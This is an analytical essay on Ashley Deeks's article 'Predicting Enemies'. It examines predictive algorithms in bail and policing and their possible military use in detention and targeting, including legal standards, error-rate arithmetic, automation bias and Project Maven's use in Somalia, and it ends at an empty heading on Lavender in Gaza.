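# Ashley Deeks's "Predicting Enemies": machine learning in military detention and targeting

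## What does Deeks argue, and which tools and laws does she start from?

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks published the article *Predicting Enemies* in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2018. It is about predictive algorithms, computer procedures that use data about past cases to estimate how likely an event or behaviour is. American courts were already using them to help decide who should wait for trial in jail, and police departments were using them to help decide which streets to patrol. Deeks asked what would happen when the US military took up similar methods to help decide whom to detain, where to patrol and whom to attack.

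Deeks knew the military's legal problems from working in government. She spent ten years in the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser, including time at the Baghdad embassy during Iraq's constitutional negotiations, according to the Miller Center's page on her later book, *The Double Black Box*. One of her posts covered political-military affairs, according to a 2019 review by her former colleague Kristen Eichensehr for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend recent scholarship. Deeks then joined the law faculty at the University of Virginia, where she is now vice dean. She returned to government in 2021–22 as deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy.

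Deeks argues that the predictive algorithms used in criminal justice, or similar ones, "inevitably will migrate" into national security. She warns that the problems they have caused at home will be worse in war, because the military knows less about the people it is judging and courts seldom review what it does. She calls the use of an algorithm that nobody can explain in an operation that outsiders cannot see a "double black box". To address this, she wants the military to publish the law, policy and reasons behind its use of algorithms while keeping operational details secret. In her own summary of *Predicting Enemies*, written for the website Lawfare in April, Deeks (2018) linked this proposal to a letter that some 3,100 Google employees had signed against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for interpreting drone video by machine. She thought more openness might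 ease such concerns.

### From past cases to a score

In a bail decision, for example, a judge has to estimate whether a defendant, if released, will flee or commit another crime. To build a tool for this, programmers collect the records of people whom courts released in the past. Each record contains facts the judge could have known at the time, such as age, charge and criminal history, along with a label showing whether the person later returned to court.

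The program begins with more or less arbitrary weights on those facts. It predicts the outcome of each past case, compares the prediction with the label, and shifts the weights so as to shrink the error, over and over. Programmers then try it on cases they held back, since a program can fit its training examples very well and still do badly on strangers. If it passes, they can enter the facts about a newly arrested person and get a probability. In one of the simplest versions, logistic regression, the probability is

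$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

where the $x$ terms are the facts, the $w$ terms are their weights and $b$ is a baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the only fact is how many court dates a defendant has missed before, that its weight is 0.9 and that the baseline is −2. Someone with a clean record scores about 12%, and someone with two missed dates about 45%. Whether 45% is high enough to justify jail is a separate matter. Wherever officials draw the line, they are choosing how many harmless people to lock up for each person who would have absconded.

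This is machine learning because the program sets its own weights from examples, whereas older software followed rules that people wrote. More elaborate models combine the facts in ways that even their makers may be unable to follow. Deeks notes that most of the systems she discusses are "supervised", meaning that they need labelled examples. (In a footnote she calls her example of handwriting recognition "reinforcement learning", but training on labelled handwriting samples is a standard case of supervised learning.) She suggests that a military with few labelled cases might use "unsupervised" methods, which look for patterns in unlabelled data. Officers would then have to judge whether any of the patterns helped to identify members of an armed group.

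### The civilian models and what became of them

Deeks begins with courtroom tools. Judges in Arizona, Kentucky and New Jersey, among other places, consult bail algorithms, and Deeks cites a study of New York City arrests in which an algorithm predicted better than the judges had who would offend while on bail. Many states' parole boards use the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, which draws on an offender's answers about work, money, family, friends, hobbies, drug use and attitudes to crime. Several states use COMPAS for sentencing. It is a commercial questionnaire that produces risk scores, and its fairness to Black defendants is disputed. COMPAS does not use machine learning, as Deeks points out, so her subject is wider than artificial intelligence.

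Police prediction tools focus on either places or people. Deeks's main example of a place-based tool is HunchLab, which uses data on past crimes, the weather, the locations of bars and schools, the sports calendar and phases of the moon. It divides a city into 500-foot squares, estimates how many crimes will occur in each, and maps the squares where it expects the most.

Philadelphia tried HunchLab in a randomised experiment in 2015 and 2016. According to CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia (Pa.) Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)*, a US Justice Department review, researchers randomly assigned twenty police districts to four groups of five. Districts in the first group each used a marked car mainly to patrol the squares where HunchLab predicted crime. Those in the second used an unmarked car in the same way. In the third, officers only heard at roll call where the squares were, and the fourth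 carried on as usual. The researchers first tested the effect on daytime property crime, then randomly reassigned the districts and tested the effect on violent crime at night.

Districts with marked cars had 46% less property crime than ordinary districts. The other two methods made no significant difference to it. Violent crime was 24% higher with marked cars and 56% higher with roll-call briefings. CrimeSolutions rates the programme "Ineffective".

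These percentages could be too high or too low, because few crimes happen in any one 500-foot square over a few months and a handful of incidents can change the result a lot. Jerry Ratcliffe, the criminologist who led the research, acknowledges the statistical limits but still thinks the marked cars reduced some property crime. He estimates that the expected weekly count across whole districts was 3 to 8% lower. Even if he is right, the experiment cannot show how much the software contributed, because the ordinary districts had neither a forecast nor a dedicated car. A dedicated car might have done as well in squares that an experienced sergeant had picked.

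ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection company now called SoundThinking, announced its purchase of HunchLab in October 2018, according to its press archive. The company renamed the product Missions. The digital-rights group EFF objects that PredPol, HunchLab's main rival, has become part of the same company. In February 2026, SoundThinking was still selling software that directs patrols, under the name ResourceRouter.

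Chicago's Strategic Subject List belongs to the second family. Deeks describes it as a ranking of about 1,400 people by how likely they were to be involved in a shooting or homicide, as perpetrator or victim. The inputs she lists include past offences, reported gang ties and the records of people arrested at the same time. By the time she wrote, the list had grown well beyond 1,400 people. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), 399,412 people had a score in July 2018. Anyone arrested in the four years before a calculation, even for a non-violent misdemeanour, received a score, but a gunshot victim with no arrest record did not. The list's fifth version, already in use in 2016, had also stopped counting arrests made alongside other high-risk people. This change slightly weakens the parallel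 with the military, because judging people partly by their associates is one of the practices Deeks expects the military to borrow.

The inspectors called the scores unreliable, but they had not measured how often the predictions came true. They found that nobody had updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, and that an arrest raised a person's score even if a court later acquitted him. One district commander guessed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but police records confirmed 16.3% as members. Every sworn officer could look up the scores, and some scores reached prosecutors.

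Neither the department nor its contracted evaluator, the RAND Corporation, ever assessed the accuracy or effect of versions two to five. RAND's study of the first version, *Predictions Put Into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), examined a 2013 pilot in which the department referred people on the list to local commanders for preventive attention. When the study came out, the department replied that it had already moved on to version five. It shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants.

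Beware, the other system for rating people, was used for a shorter time in the city where it became notorious. When an emergency call came in, it searched public records and social media and gave the responding officers a threat level of red, yellow or green for a person or an address. Deeks imagines a pastor who befriends young men with arrest records and is rated red for that reason alone. She nevertheless suggests that soldiers in a city could colour-code homes and individuals in the same way to help decide who merits a closer look.

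Police in Fresno, California, had dropped the threat ratings by January 2016, more than two years before Deeks's article. They told the local public radio station that the feature wasn't worth a fight (KVPR, 2016). Later that year the city council voted 5–0 against a five-year contract for the rest of the software (Government Technology, *Fresno Council Halts Purchase of Data Software Wanted by Police*). One pastor at the meeting wanted to know which variables the system used to reach conclusions about residents. Deeks reports that the manufacturer would not tell the council how the ratings worked, but she does not mention the vote.

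So the person-based tools, which come closest to picking out an individual enemy, have a weaker record than tools that forecast where crime will happen. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 overview, describes the most disciplined form of place-based forecasting as an extension of "hot spots" policing, which concentrates officers where crime clusters and has some of the best evidence in criminology behind it. Government interest in rating individuals has continued nonetheless. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quoted a finding by the news site 404 Media that the US Border Patrol runs units which analyse Americans' financial activity and pass tips to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

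### Why she expects the military to follow

Deeks's case for the transfer starts from the kind of war the United States had been fighting since 2001. In a war between states, soldiers wear uniforms and have fairly predictable roles. The conflicts with Al Qaeda and the Islamic State, however, were non-international armed conflicts, meaning that at least one side was a non-state armed group. Members of such groups rarely identify themselves, and some people support the groups only occasionally.

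The enemy's next move was also harder to predict. Intelligence officers used to study the written doctrine of an opponent such as the Soviet Army and apply it to the terrain to predict where the opponent would probably go. That method fails against a group with no formal doctrine. Deeks thinks an algorithm trained on thousands of past attacks could be an attractive substitute, much as police can use HunchLab without knowing what burglars are planning. The military had already deployed an algorithm in Iraq in 2006 that helped anticipate where insurgents were placing roadside bombs.

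Another reason is the number of people detained. By Deeks's count, the United States detained at least 150,000 people in Afghanistan and Iraq, and it repeatedly had to decide which of them it could safely release. She thinks these decisions closely resemble those of bail judges and parole boards. The military can also copy the civilian tools, which is partly why she expects algorithms of this kind to arrive well before weapons that select and kill targets on their own.

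### The rules on attack

Any algorithm that helps to choose targets has to work within the law of armed conflict, the international rules on conduct in war. Deeks sets out its main requirements for attacks:

- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell fighters and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage.
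- **Proportionality.** A lawful target is still off limits if the attack can be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- **Precautions.** Commanders must take constant care to spare civilians, and must do what is feasible to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to them.

Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and when that participation begins and ends is contested. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed that an act counts as direct participation only if it reaches a certain threshold of harm, causes that harm directly, and aims to help one side at the other's expense. To apply any of these rules, a commander needs to know who and where people are, and Deeks presumes that militaries would welcome algorithms that helped to supply this information.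 She also expects programmers to find it very hard to turn such disputed concepts into code.

### What the article leaves out

Deeks writes about "more modest algorithms" that recommend a target or a patrol route, not about autonomous weapons, which dominated the academic writing on machine learning and war at the time. She assumes throughout that one or more officials or soldiers make the final decision about whether each detention, patrol or attack is lawful and sensible. Much therefore depends on how people respond to an algorithm's recommendation.

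The evidence for Deeks's forecast is weaker than the word "inevitably" suggests. In one footnote she says she has found no evidence that the military is studying law-enforcement algorithms for inspiration, though it may already have comparable ones of its own. In another she writes that little information is available about how far the military already uses algorithms to direct its operations, and that she hopes to start a broader public conversation about the possibility. She bases her prediction mainly on the similarity between law-enforcement and military tasks, and on a few known military projects that support it.

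## Can an algorithm help decide whom a military should detain?

In a war between states, an army may hold a captured enemy soldier as a prisoner of war until active hostilities end, however dangerous he personally is, so a risk score would add nothing to the decision to detain him. EJIL: Talk!'s *GC IV* explains that soldiers have a right to fight and pose a threat because of their status. Many also have a duty under their own country's law to try to rejoin their forces.

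Prediction matters a great deal in the detention of civilians. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 allows a state to intern civilians (detain them for security reasons without a criminal charge) only as an exception. On its own territory, a state may intern a foreign civilian "only if the security of the Detaining Power makes it absolutely necessary" (article 42). In occupied territory, it needs "imperative reasons of security" (article 78).

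Neither article says what the civilian must have done. Orkin (2024), in *The internment of protected persons and the Fourth Geneva Convention*, relies on a test from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, under which the state must have "serious and legitimate reasons" to think that the person may seriously harm its security, such as by sabotage or espionage. Orkin, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), adds that the state must eventually establish these grounds for each person, even if it rounded up many people at once. Milder measures must also be inadequate. Norway's military reads the rule this way, according to the ICRC's *Internment pursuant to the Fourth Geneva Convention during an international armed conflict* (2024), and its examples of milder measures are ordering someone to leave an area or to report regularly to the police.

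The state must then keep checking whether the grounds still hold. On its own territory, a court or administrative board must reconsider each case as soon as possible and then at least twice a year (article 43). In occupied territory, internees can appeal, and a competent body should review their cases every six months if possible (article 78). The convention does not expressly regulate internment by an army that is still invading, but EJIL: Talk! reports that the ICRC's updated 2025 commentary lists article 78 among the rules that can apply at that stage. If states accept this reading, they will have to assess civilians individually in the first days of a war, when they know least about them.

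The law requires much less in non-international armed conflicts, Deeks's main interest. The treaties give little guidance on whom a state may detain and do not require it to review anyone's case. The United States nevertheless created review procedures in Iraq, Afghanistan and Guantanamo. The Guantanamo boards, set up in 2004, assessed whether each man remained a threat to the United States and its allies. Under rules that Deeks quotes, reviewers in Afghanistan also had to consider a detainee's potential for "rehabilitation, reconciliation, and eventual reintegration into society". Officials were therefore already making the kind of forecast that an algorithm might improve.

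### How a detention algorithm would work

Deeks sees two uses for such a tool. It could help officers decide soon after a capture whether to hold someone for longer, much as a bail algorithm helps a judge. It could also help at each later review, as parole software does.

The military would first need records. It has few when a conflict begins, but as it detains people it learns their tribe and neighbourhood, their associates, the routes they travel and how their group fights. It would then have to find out what happened to the people it released, especially whether they returned to combat. Programmers could train an algorithm on these cases, as they would for bail decisions. Officers would consider its score for a new detainee alongside other intelligence, apply the legal standard themselves and decide.

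A military algorithm would have to account for some things that bail courts can ignore. The war may have changed while a detainee was in custody. His group may be permanently hostile to the United States, like Al Qaeda, or may have fought it only when that was convenient, as Deeks says of Iraq's Mahdi Army. The military might need separate algorithms for different enemies. Deeks admits that some of the most relevant facts are hard to quantify, such as how committed a detainee is to his group and whether his family would talk him out of fighting.

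Deeks's main example is Iraq, where US forces held and released tens of thousands of people between 2003 and 2009. She argues that they might have made better choices about whom to hold if they had kept detailed, accurate records. She cites news reports that many people who later joined the Islamic State had spent time in American detention in Iraq, and takes this as a sign of how much good predictions matter. But some of these people became radicals inside the camps. A record of who fought after release therefore partly reflects the effects of detention, and a model trained on it could not show how dangerous detainees would have been if released immediately.

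### The bail study behind her optimism

Deeks's best evidence that an algorithm might outdo officials comes from New York. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues obtained the records of 758,027 defendants arrested there between 2008 and 2013 whose release a judge had to decide on. They trained their program on 443,751 cases, tested it on another 110,938 and set aside about 203,000 for a final check. The program used each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including missed court dates.

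Deeks writes that the algorithm would lead to about 20% less crime. In the main New York results, however, "crime" means only a defendant's failure to appear in court, which was the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The researchers also tested other definitions, including violent offences, and say that the algorithm still had an advantage.

Judges often released defendants whom the program rated as very risky. The program put the average chance of missing court at 62.6% for the riskiest 1% of defendants. Judges released 48.5% of this group, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

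Showing that the program would have made better decisions overall is harder. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and nobody can observe what the rest would have done if released. Suppose that, among defendants with similar records, the judges had jailed the ones who seemed evasive in person. Estimates based on the released defendants would then understate the risk of freeing the jailed ones, and so overstate the program's advantage over the judges.

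The researchers got around part of this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, who received cases more or less at random. Strict judges drew their extra detainees from across the whole range of predicted risk. If they had ranked defendants well, those detainees should have been the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges released. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more defendants and reduced missed appearances by 18.7%. By jailing people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points. This comparison considers only whom to jail in addition to those already detained, so it does not require guessing how the people already in jail would have behaved.

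To estimate the effect of re-ranking everyone, however, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. In the published version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimate that the program could cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same share of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. These figures come from simulations, and no judge in the study used the program.

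Other research also suggests that human predictions could be improved. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting pretrial misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment in which ordinary people had predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm. They got the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people in three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants did not learn immediately whether each answer was right, which officers on a review board seldom do either.

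A military would find it much harder to run a study like New York's. Courts know whether a defendant returned to court, but a military learns that a former detainee is fighting again only if it captures, kills or otherwise identifies him. Some of the people it recorded as harmless would have returned to fighting unnoticed. The military would also have to assign similar cases at random to review boards that differ in strictness.

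### What a flag would be worth

Even a fairly accurate tool can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a military holds 10,000 people and that 1,000 of them would fight again if released. The tool flags 80% of these, and also 20% of the other 9,000. It has then flagged 800 future fighters and 1,800 harmless people, so only 31% of its 2,600 flags are right. In general, the share of correct flags is

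$$\frac{sb}{sb + f(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the share of detainees who would fight again (here 0.1), $s$ is the share of those people whom the tool flags (0.8), and $f$ is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless people whom it flags (0.2).

Now suppose the military takes the tool to a new region, where it still flags 80% of future fighters but the false-positive rate doubles to 40%. It flags 3,600 harmless people, and only 18% of the people it flags are future fighters. Officers would see the same kind of score as before.

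The convention gives no percentage for deciding whether a 31% chance would amount to "imperative reasons of security". The Yugoslavia tribunal's test requires serious reasons to think that someone *may* do grave harm, so a probability below one half is not obviously too low. What the tool predicts matters as much as the percentage. Deeks says the military would presumably want it to estimate whether a civilian poses an "imperative threat to security" rather than a "scintilla" of one. If programmers counted any later contact with an armed group as a return to fighting, a high score would be weak evidence of grave danger. Officers also couldn't use the score to determine whether making the person report to the police would contain the danger.

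Jelena Pejic, a former senior legal adviser at the ICRC, wants a much stricter standard. She argues in a 2025 Lieber Institute article on AI in military detention, *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, that models should recommend detention only with very high confidence. If nine out of ten flags had to be right, the tool in the invented example could wrongly flag only about 89 of the 9,000 harmless people while still finding 800 future fighters. That is a false-positive rate of about 1%.

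The same tool is much more useful for deciding whom to release. Of the 7,400 people it does not flag, 200 (2.7%) would fight again, compared with 10% of all detainees. In a 2019 post on the ICRC's blog, Deeks asked whether a military should release people with low scores unless an official makes a compelling case for holding them. On these numbers, that would be easier to defend than interning people because of high scores.

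### The objections and her replies

Deeks accepts that a military will have worse data than a court. She describes a team in Iraq that tried to use big data against roadside bombs. The soldiers responsible for collecting the data gave it low priority because they were busy trying to survive the bombs. Bombs that exploded also left less information than bombs that failed, so the government knew most about the least effective ones. In 2019 she added that officers had told her the military's data is scattered across many systems. She recommends preserving data in usable form, drawing on criminal cases and allies' records, and testing any algorithm repeatedly. She also foresees that allies may hesitate to share data that could be used to train a detention or targeting tool.

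Programmers may also misunderstand the data they have. Deeks points out that so many men in Yemen and Afghanistan carry weapons that owning one is weak evidence of how dangerous someone is. A program trained on good local records should give gun ownership little weight, since men who returned to fighting and men who did not would own guns at similar rates. But it could give gun ownership too much weight if programmers import weights from another country, or if the records come from analysts who treated every gun owner as a threat.

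The dispute over COMPAS, the American questionnaire for scoring offenders, shows that people can disagree about bias even when they are looking at the same results. According to the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019), the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that COMPAS made errors at a similar overall rate for Black and white defendants. But among people whom police did not arrest again, it had disproportionately classified Black defendants as high-risk. The manufacturer replied that COMPAS met a different standard, "predictive parity", under which a high score should be equally reliable for both groups. Deeks cites both sides in a footnote without choosing between them.

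Both standards are reasonable, but a tool may be unable to meet them together. Suppose a military holds 1,000 detainees from each of two districts, with 100 future fighters in the first group and 300 in the second. In each group, the tool flags 80% of the future fighters, and half of the people it flags are future fighters. It therefore wrongly flags 80 of the 900 harmless people from the first district, or 9%, and 240 of the 700 from the second, or 34%. Its flags are equally reliable for both districts, but a harmless person from the second is almost four times as likely to be flagged. The military would have to decide whether it could accept this, and the convention's ban on adverse distinction between civilians would be relevant. The difference in the number of future fighters might also not be real. Deeks explains that if police arrest Black men more often than others for the same conduct,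 an algorithm trained on arrests will overestimate their risk. Troops who raid one district more than another could distort the records in the same way.

In her 2019 post, Deeks drew on a broader warning from the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian and his co-authors about the "portability trap," in which people move an algorithm from one social setting to another without seeing that it may mislead or do harm there. American criminal justice tools rely heavily on past convictions, which the government has had to support with substantial evidence, and even an arrest requires probable cause. A military's labels of "threat" and "non-threat" would probably not have been tested as rigorously. Hackett and Comninos, two ICRC officials, described a legal version of the trap in November 2025. A system designed for high-security prisons, for example, would not suit prisoners of war, who should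 have extensive freedom of movement within their camp.

Several people told Deeks that detention algorithms are unfair at root, because they judge a person by what others have done. One judge said that he considers only the characteristics of the person in front of him. The objection has legal force too, since a state may intern people only because of their own activities and may not use detention as collective punishment. Deeks gives three answers:

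- If tests show that an algorithm predicts more reliably, a military might still want to use it, and it will sometimes recommend release.
- Officials would make the final decision and could take account of things the algorithm leaves out, such as remorse.
- Judges who say that they look only at the individual surely draw on their memories of similar defendants, so they have "algorithms" of their own.

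The last answer is the most convincing, because nobody can predict behaviour without relying on past cases. The second looks weaker after the bail study. Kleinberg and colleagues trained another program to predict judges' decisions from the written facts alone, and releasing people according to its predictions worked better than the judges' actual decisions. Whatever else the judges had noticed seems to have misled them. An officer's impression of remorse might also mislead, and there is a separate risk that officers would defer to the machine.

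Accuracy cannot settle the legal objection, because it also matters which facts go into the score. A score based on what a detainee did himself, such as carrying messages for a bomb-maker, is at least evidence about his own activities, whereas one based on his tribe and his street is not, even if it predicts well.

### Could anyone build one during a war?

Tess Bridgeman, a national-security lawyer who replied to Deeks in the same blog series, doubts that a military could build a usable model during a conflict. A trained model works on new people only if they resemble the people in its training data. In a war, alliances shift, and what was once a sign of hostility may later point to the wrong people. Communities on the other side have little reason to give information to the army holding their relatives. Before programmers could start, the military would need to have detained a good number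 of people and to know whether it had been right about them. Bridgeman expects high error rates as a result. She argues that deferring too much to such a model could be inconsistent with a rule that permits internment only when absolutely necessary.

Bridgeman probably overstates how much data is needed when she writes that such systems generally involve millions of data points. The New York researchers trained theirs on fewer than half a million cases. Even logistic regression, the simple formula in the earlier bail example, did better than the judges, although machine learning produced a 25% larger gain. But Bridgeman's argument about instability does not depend on the size of the dataset. New York's courts did much the same work in 2013 as in 2008, whereas an insurgency can change sides within months. A new war would be a less promising setting than a long occupation or a conflict like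 Israel's with Hamas, where Deeks expects the army to have extensive information about almost everyone it captures. Even there, Bridgeman would want to know whether the tool was more accurate, cheaper or faster than the existing reviews.

Writing for the Lieber Institute in 2025, Pejic found no publicly confirmed case in which an algorithm alone had driven a decision to detain. Apart from biometrics, she found hardly any public record of militaries using AI in wartime detention. Coalition forces in Afghanistan collected biometric data (fingerprints, iris scans and photographs) from almost nine million people, and a US programme in Iraq enrolled about two million. Soldiers used the Afghan records to check detainees against watchlists and link them to evidence of insurgent activity, which helped commanders decide whom to hold or release. A fingerprint match identifies a person without predicting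 what he will do, but it could help a military discover which former detainees had returned to fighting, the information that Deeks's algorithm would need most.

Legal guidance on prediction is only beginning to appear. The passages on internees surveyed in Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC's GC IV 2025 Commentary* mention artificial intelligence in connection with surveillance and biometric data, but not with the decision to intern. Hackett and Comninos go further and say that humans must make the legal determination individually for each internee. In their view, a system that cannot give internees meaningful reasons for their detention is unlikely to be lawful. They also want states to repeat their legal review whenever they use a tool for a new purpose or in a new kind of conflict.

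They suggest that a state could "shadow test" such a tool before relying on it, by running it on real cases without letting it influence any decision and having experts assess its output afterwards. This would protect detainees from an untested algorithm, but it would not show whether the tool was right about the people the military kept holding, since nobody would find out what they would have done if released.

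## Can an algorithm help decide whom a military should attack?

An algorithm that helps choose targets needs better evidence behind it than one that helps run a detention camp, because a review board that interns the wrong person can release him six months later, but a mistaken air strike can't be undone. Deeks discusses "tactical" algorithms, which would predict where the enemy will move or attack, and "targeting" algorithms, which would have the harder job of picking out people who may be fighters.

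### Predicting attacks

A program trained on thousands of past operations could learn where an armed group tends to go next. It could also learn what an ordinary day looks like and raise an alarm when something changes. Deeks's examples are a burst of Twitter activity among people linked to the group, and unusual car and foot traffic in a neighbourhood whose residents know an attack is coming. She adds that the most effective programs would also predict how the enemy will adapt to each American move.

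A military can test forecasts of where attacks will happen because it soon learns whether they did, although a patrol may scare off the attackers and make a good forecast look wrong. Many mistakes only waste a patrol, but sending soldiers to the wrong place may leave the right one exposed. Nobody becomes a target merely because a program predicts an attack on their street. Deeks mentions in a footnote that militaries might use the same methods to plan their own attacks, in which case a wrong forecast could do far more harm.

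### Identifying fighters

Deeks writes that if a military could collect enough information about daily life in a town, an algorithm might flag people who behave unusually so that analysts could look at them more closely. She cites an algorithm the National Security Agency used to search phone contacts for people close to Al Qaeda. She expects the military to use such tools to find members of armed groups, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and people worth stopping and questioning. But all of these people may have similar phone records, and soldiers are not allowed to attack someone just because he is worth questioning.

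The Red Cross test for direct participation shows what the records lack:

- **Threshold of harm.** The act must be likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy. Phoning a commander does none of these things in itself.
- **Direct causation.** The act must cause the harm in a single step, or be an integral part of an operation that does. The ICRC's 2009 guidance contrasts a driver who takes ammunition to a firing position at the front with one who takes it from a factory to a port. Only the first is participating directly, but drone video of the two trips could look much the same.
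- **Link to one side.** A man who shoots at looting soldiers to protect his family may harm them directly without meaning to help their enemy.

Timing is also a problem, because a civilian loses protection from attack only while he participates in hostilities, whereas a program's assessment of him draws on months of data. Members of an armed group are easier to target lawfully, but lawyers disagree about who counts as a member. The ICRC includes only people with a continuous fighting role, and the United States takes a broader view. Programmers would have to choose a definition before they could label the training data.

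Fighters are also rare in most towns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 of a city's million adults are fighters. A tool that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else produces 4,000 correct flags and 9,950 wrong ones, so 29% of its flags are right. With the 20% false-positive rate from the earlier detention example, 2% would be right. A larger share of the detention tool's flags were right because it started with people whom soldiers already had some reason to hold.

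### Bad data and borrowed software

Deeks warns that algorithms will fail if their data is outdated, mistaken or collected for another purpose. One of her examples is roadside bombs in Iraq, where records were better for the bombs that failed to explode. Data on people could be skewed in the same way, since a military may know most about the fighters who were careless enough to get caught.

Deeks's example of software used for the wrong purpose is the Patriot air-defence system. She writes that the military developed a program for the upper atmosphere, where it could treat every target as hostile, and then used it lower down, where it shot down two friendly aircraft. (She describes the program as working "against" Patriot missiles, but Patriot was the system that fired.) The aircraft were a British Tornado, in March 2003, and a US Navy F/A-18, in April 2003, and three airmen died.

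Official findings support her general point but give a more complicated explanation. Britain's Ministry of Defence concluded in 2004 that the Patriot system had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad, the crew had little time to decide, and the Tornado's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed. In 2005 the Pentagon's Defense Science Board also criticised friend-or-foe identification, poor links to other sensors and a largely automatic way of operating. Crews had learned to trust the software. A better-suited program, a working transponder or a more sceptical crew might each have helped.

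### Turning law into code

Some legal rules are too vague for a program to apply as they stand. Proportionality is the clearest case. If $H$ is the civilian harm that a commander expects and $A$ is the military advantage, a program needs an exchange rate $k$ so that it can rule out any attack in which

$$H > kA$$

Software can help estimate $H$, for instance from the size of a bomb and the number of people in a building. But the law doesn't specify a value for $k$ or a unit for $A$. It forbids "excessive" harm, and a tribunal would ask what a reasonable military commander would have done.

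Venkatasubramanian made the general point in a 2019 post for the ICRC's blog that a model needs precise definitions, which legal language often lacks. Someone therefore has to choose a number that lawmakers left unspecified. Deeks worries that this person will rarely be a lawyer, and that only expert coders will be able to find the choice afterwards. She returned to the problem in a later book chapter, *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict*.

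### Deferring to the machine

Deeks assumes that a person will make the final decision, which helps only if that person is willing to disagree with the computer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations too readily, or to fail to act because the machine gave no prompt. She cites a research review that found heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make this bias worse. Soldiers in combat often face all three. Deeks also supposes that soldiers will trust computers more than judges do, because they are more used to technology. This is a guess, and experience with faulty equipment could just as well make them suspicious.

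Officers might also distrust a recommendation that nobody can explain. Deeks suggests that military doctrine should allow them to ignore a prediction if they cannot say what it is based on.

The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, gives the USS Vincennes as an example of automation bias. In 1988 this American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crootof writes that the ship's combat system had labelled the plane as a fighter, and that the crew fired despite contradictory data. The navy's investigators, however, found that the system had recorded the plane climbing while crew members were reporting that it was descending. They thought stress had led the crew to distort the evidence to fit the attack they expected. The crew might not have fired if they had trusted some of their instruments more.

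### Project Maven in Somalia

The military was already using Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme, in the field when Deeks's article appeared. The journalist Katrina Manson reports in her 2026 book *Project Maven* that the programme reached US special forces at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, compares the two years before that date with the two years after. It uses Airwars's counts of the strikes attributed to US forces and the minimum number of civilians killed. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

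| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths accompanied the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly nine out of 64 to a little over 30 out of 153, a difference small enough to be chance.

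The rules for strikes had also changed in March 2017, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that this "made a huge difference", because the military no longer had to meet the previous administration's near-certainty standard before a strike. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept also mentions that lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes and that the military relied more on private contractors. To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need to compare strikes made with and without it under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

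The study therefore cannot show that Maven caused more civilian deaths. Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%, though these figures may not apply to Somalia.

Even a correct detection may be of little help in deciding whether a target is lawful. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim of harm. Maven had correctly detected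 a vehicle, but the detection did not identify the people inside.

### Lavender in Gaza

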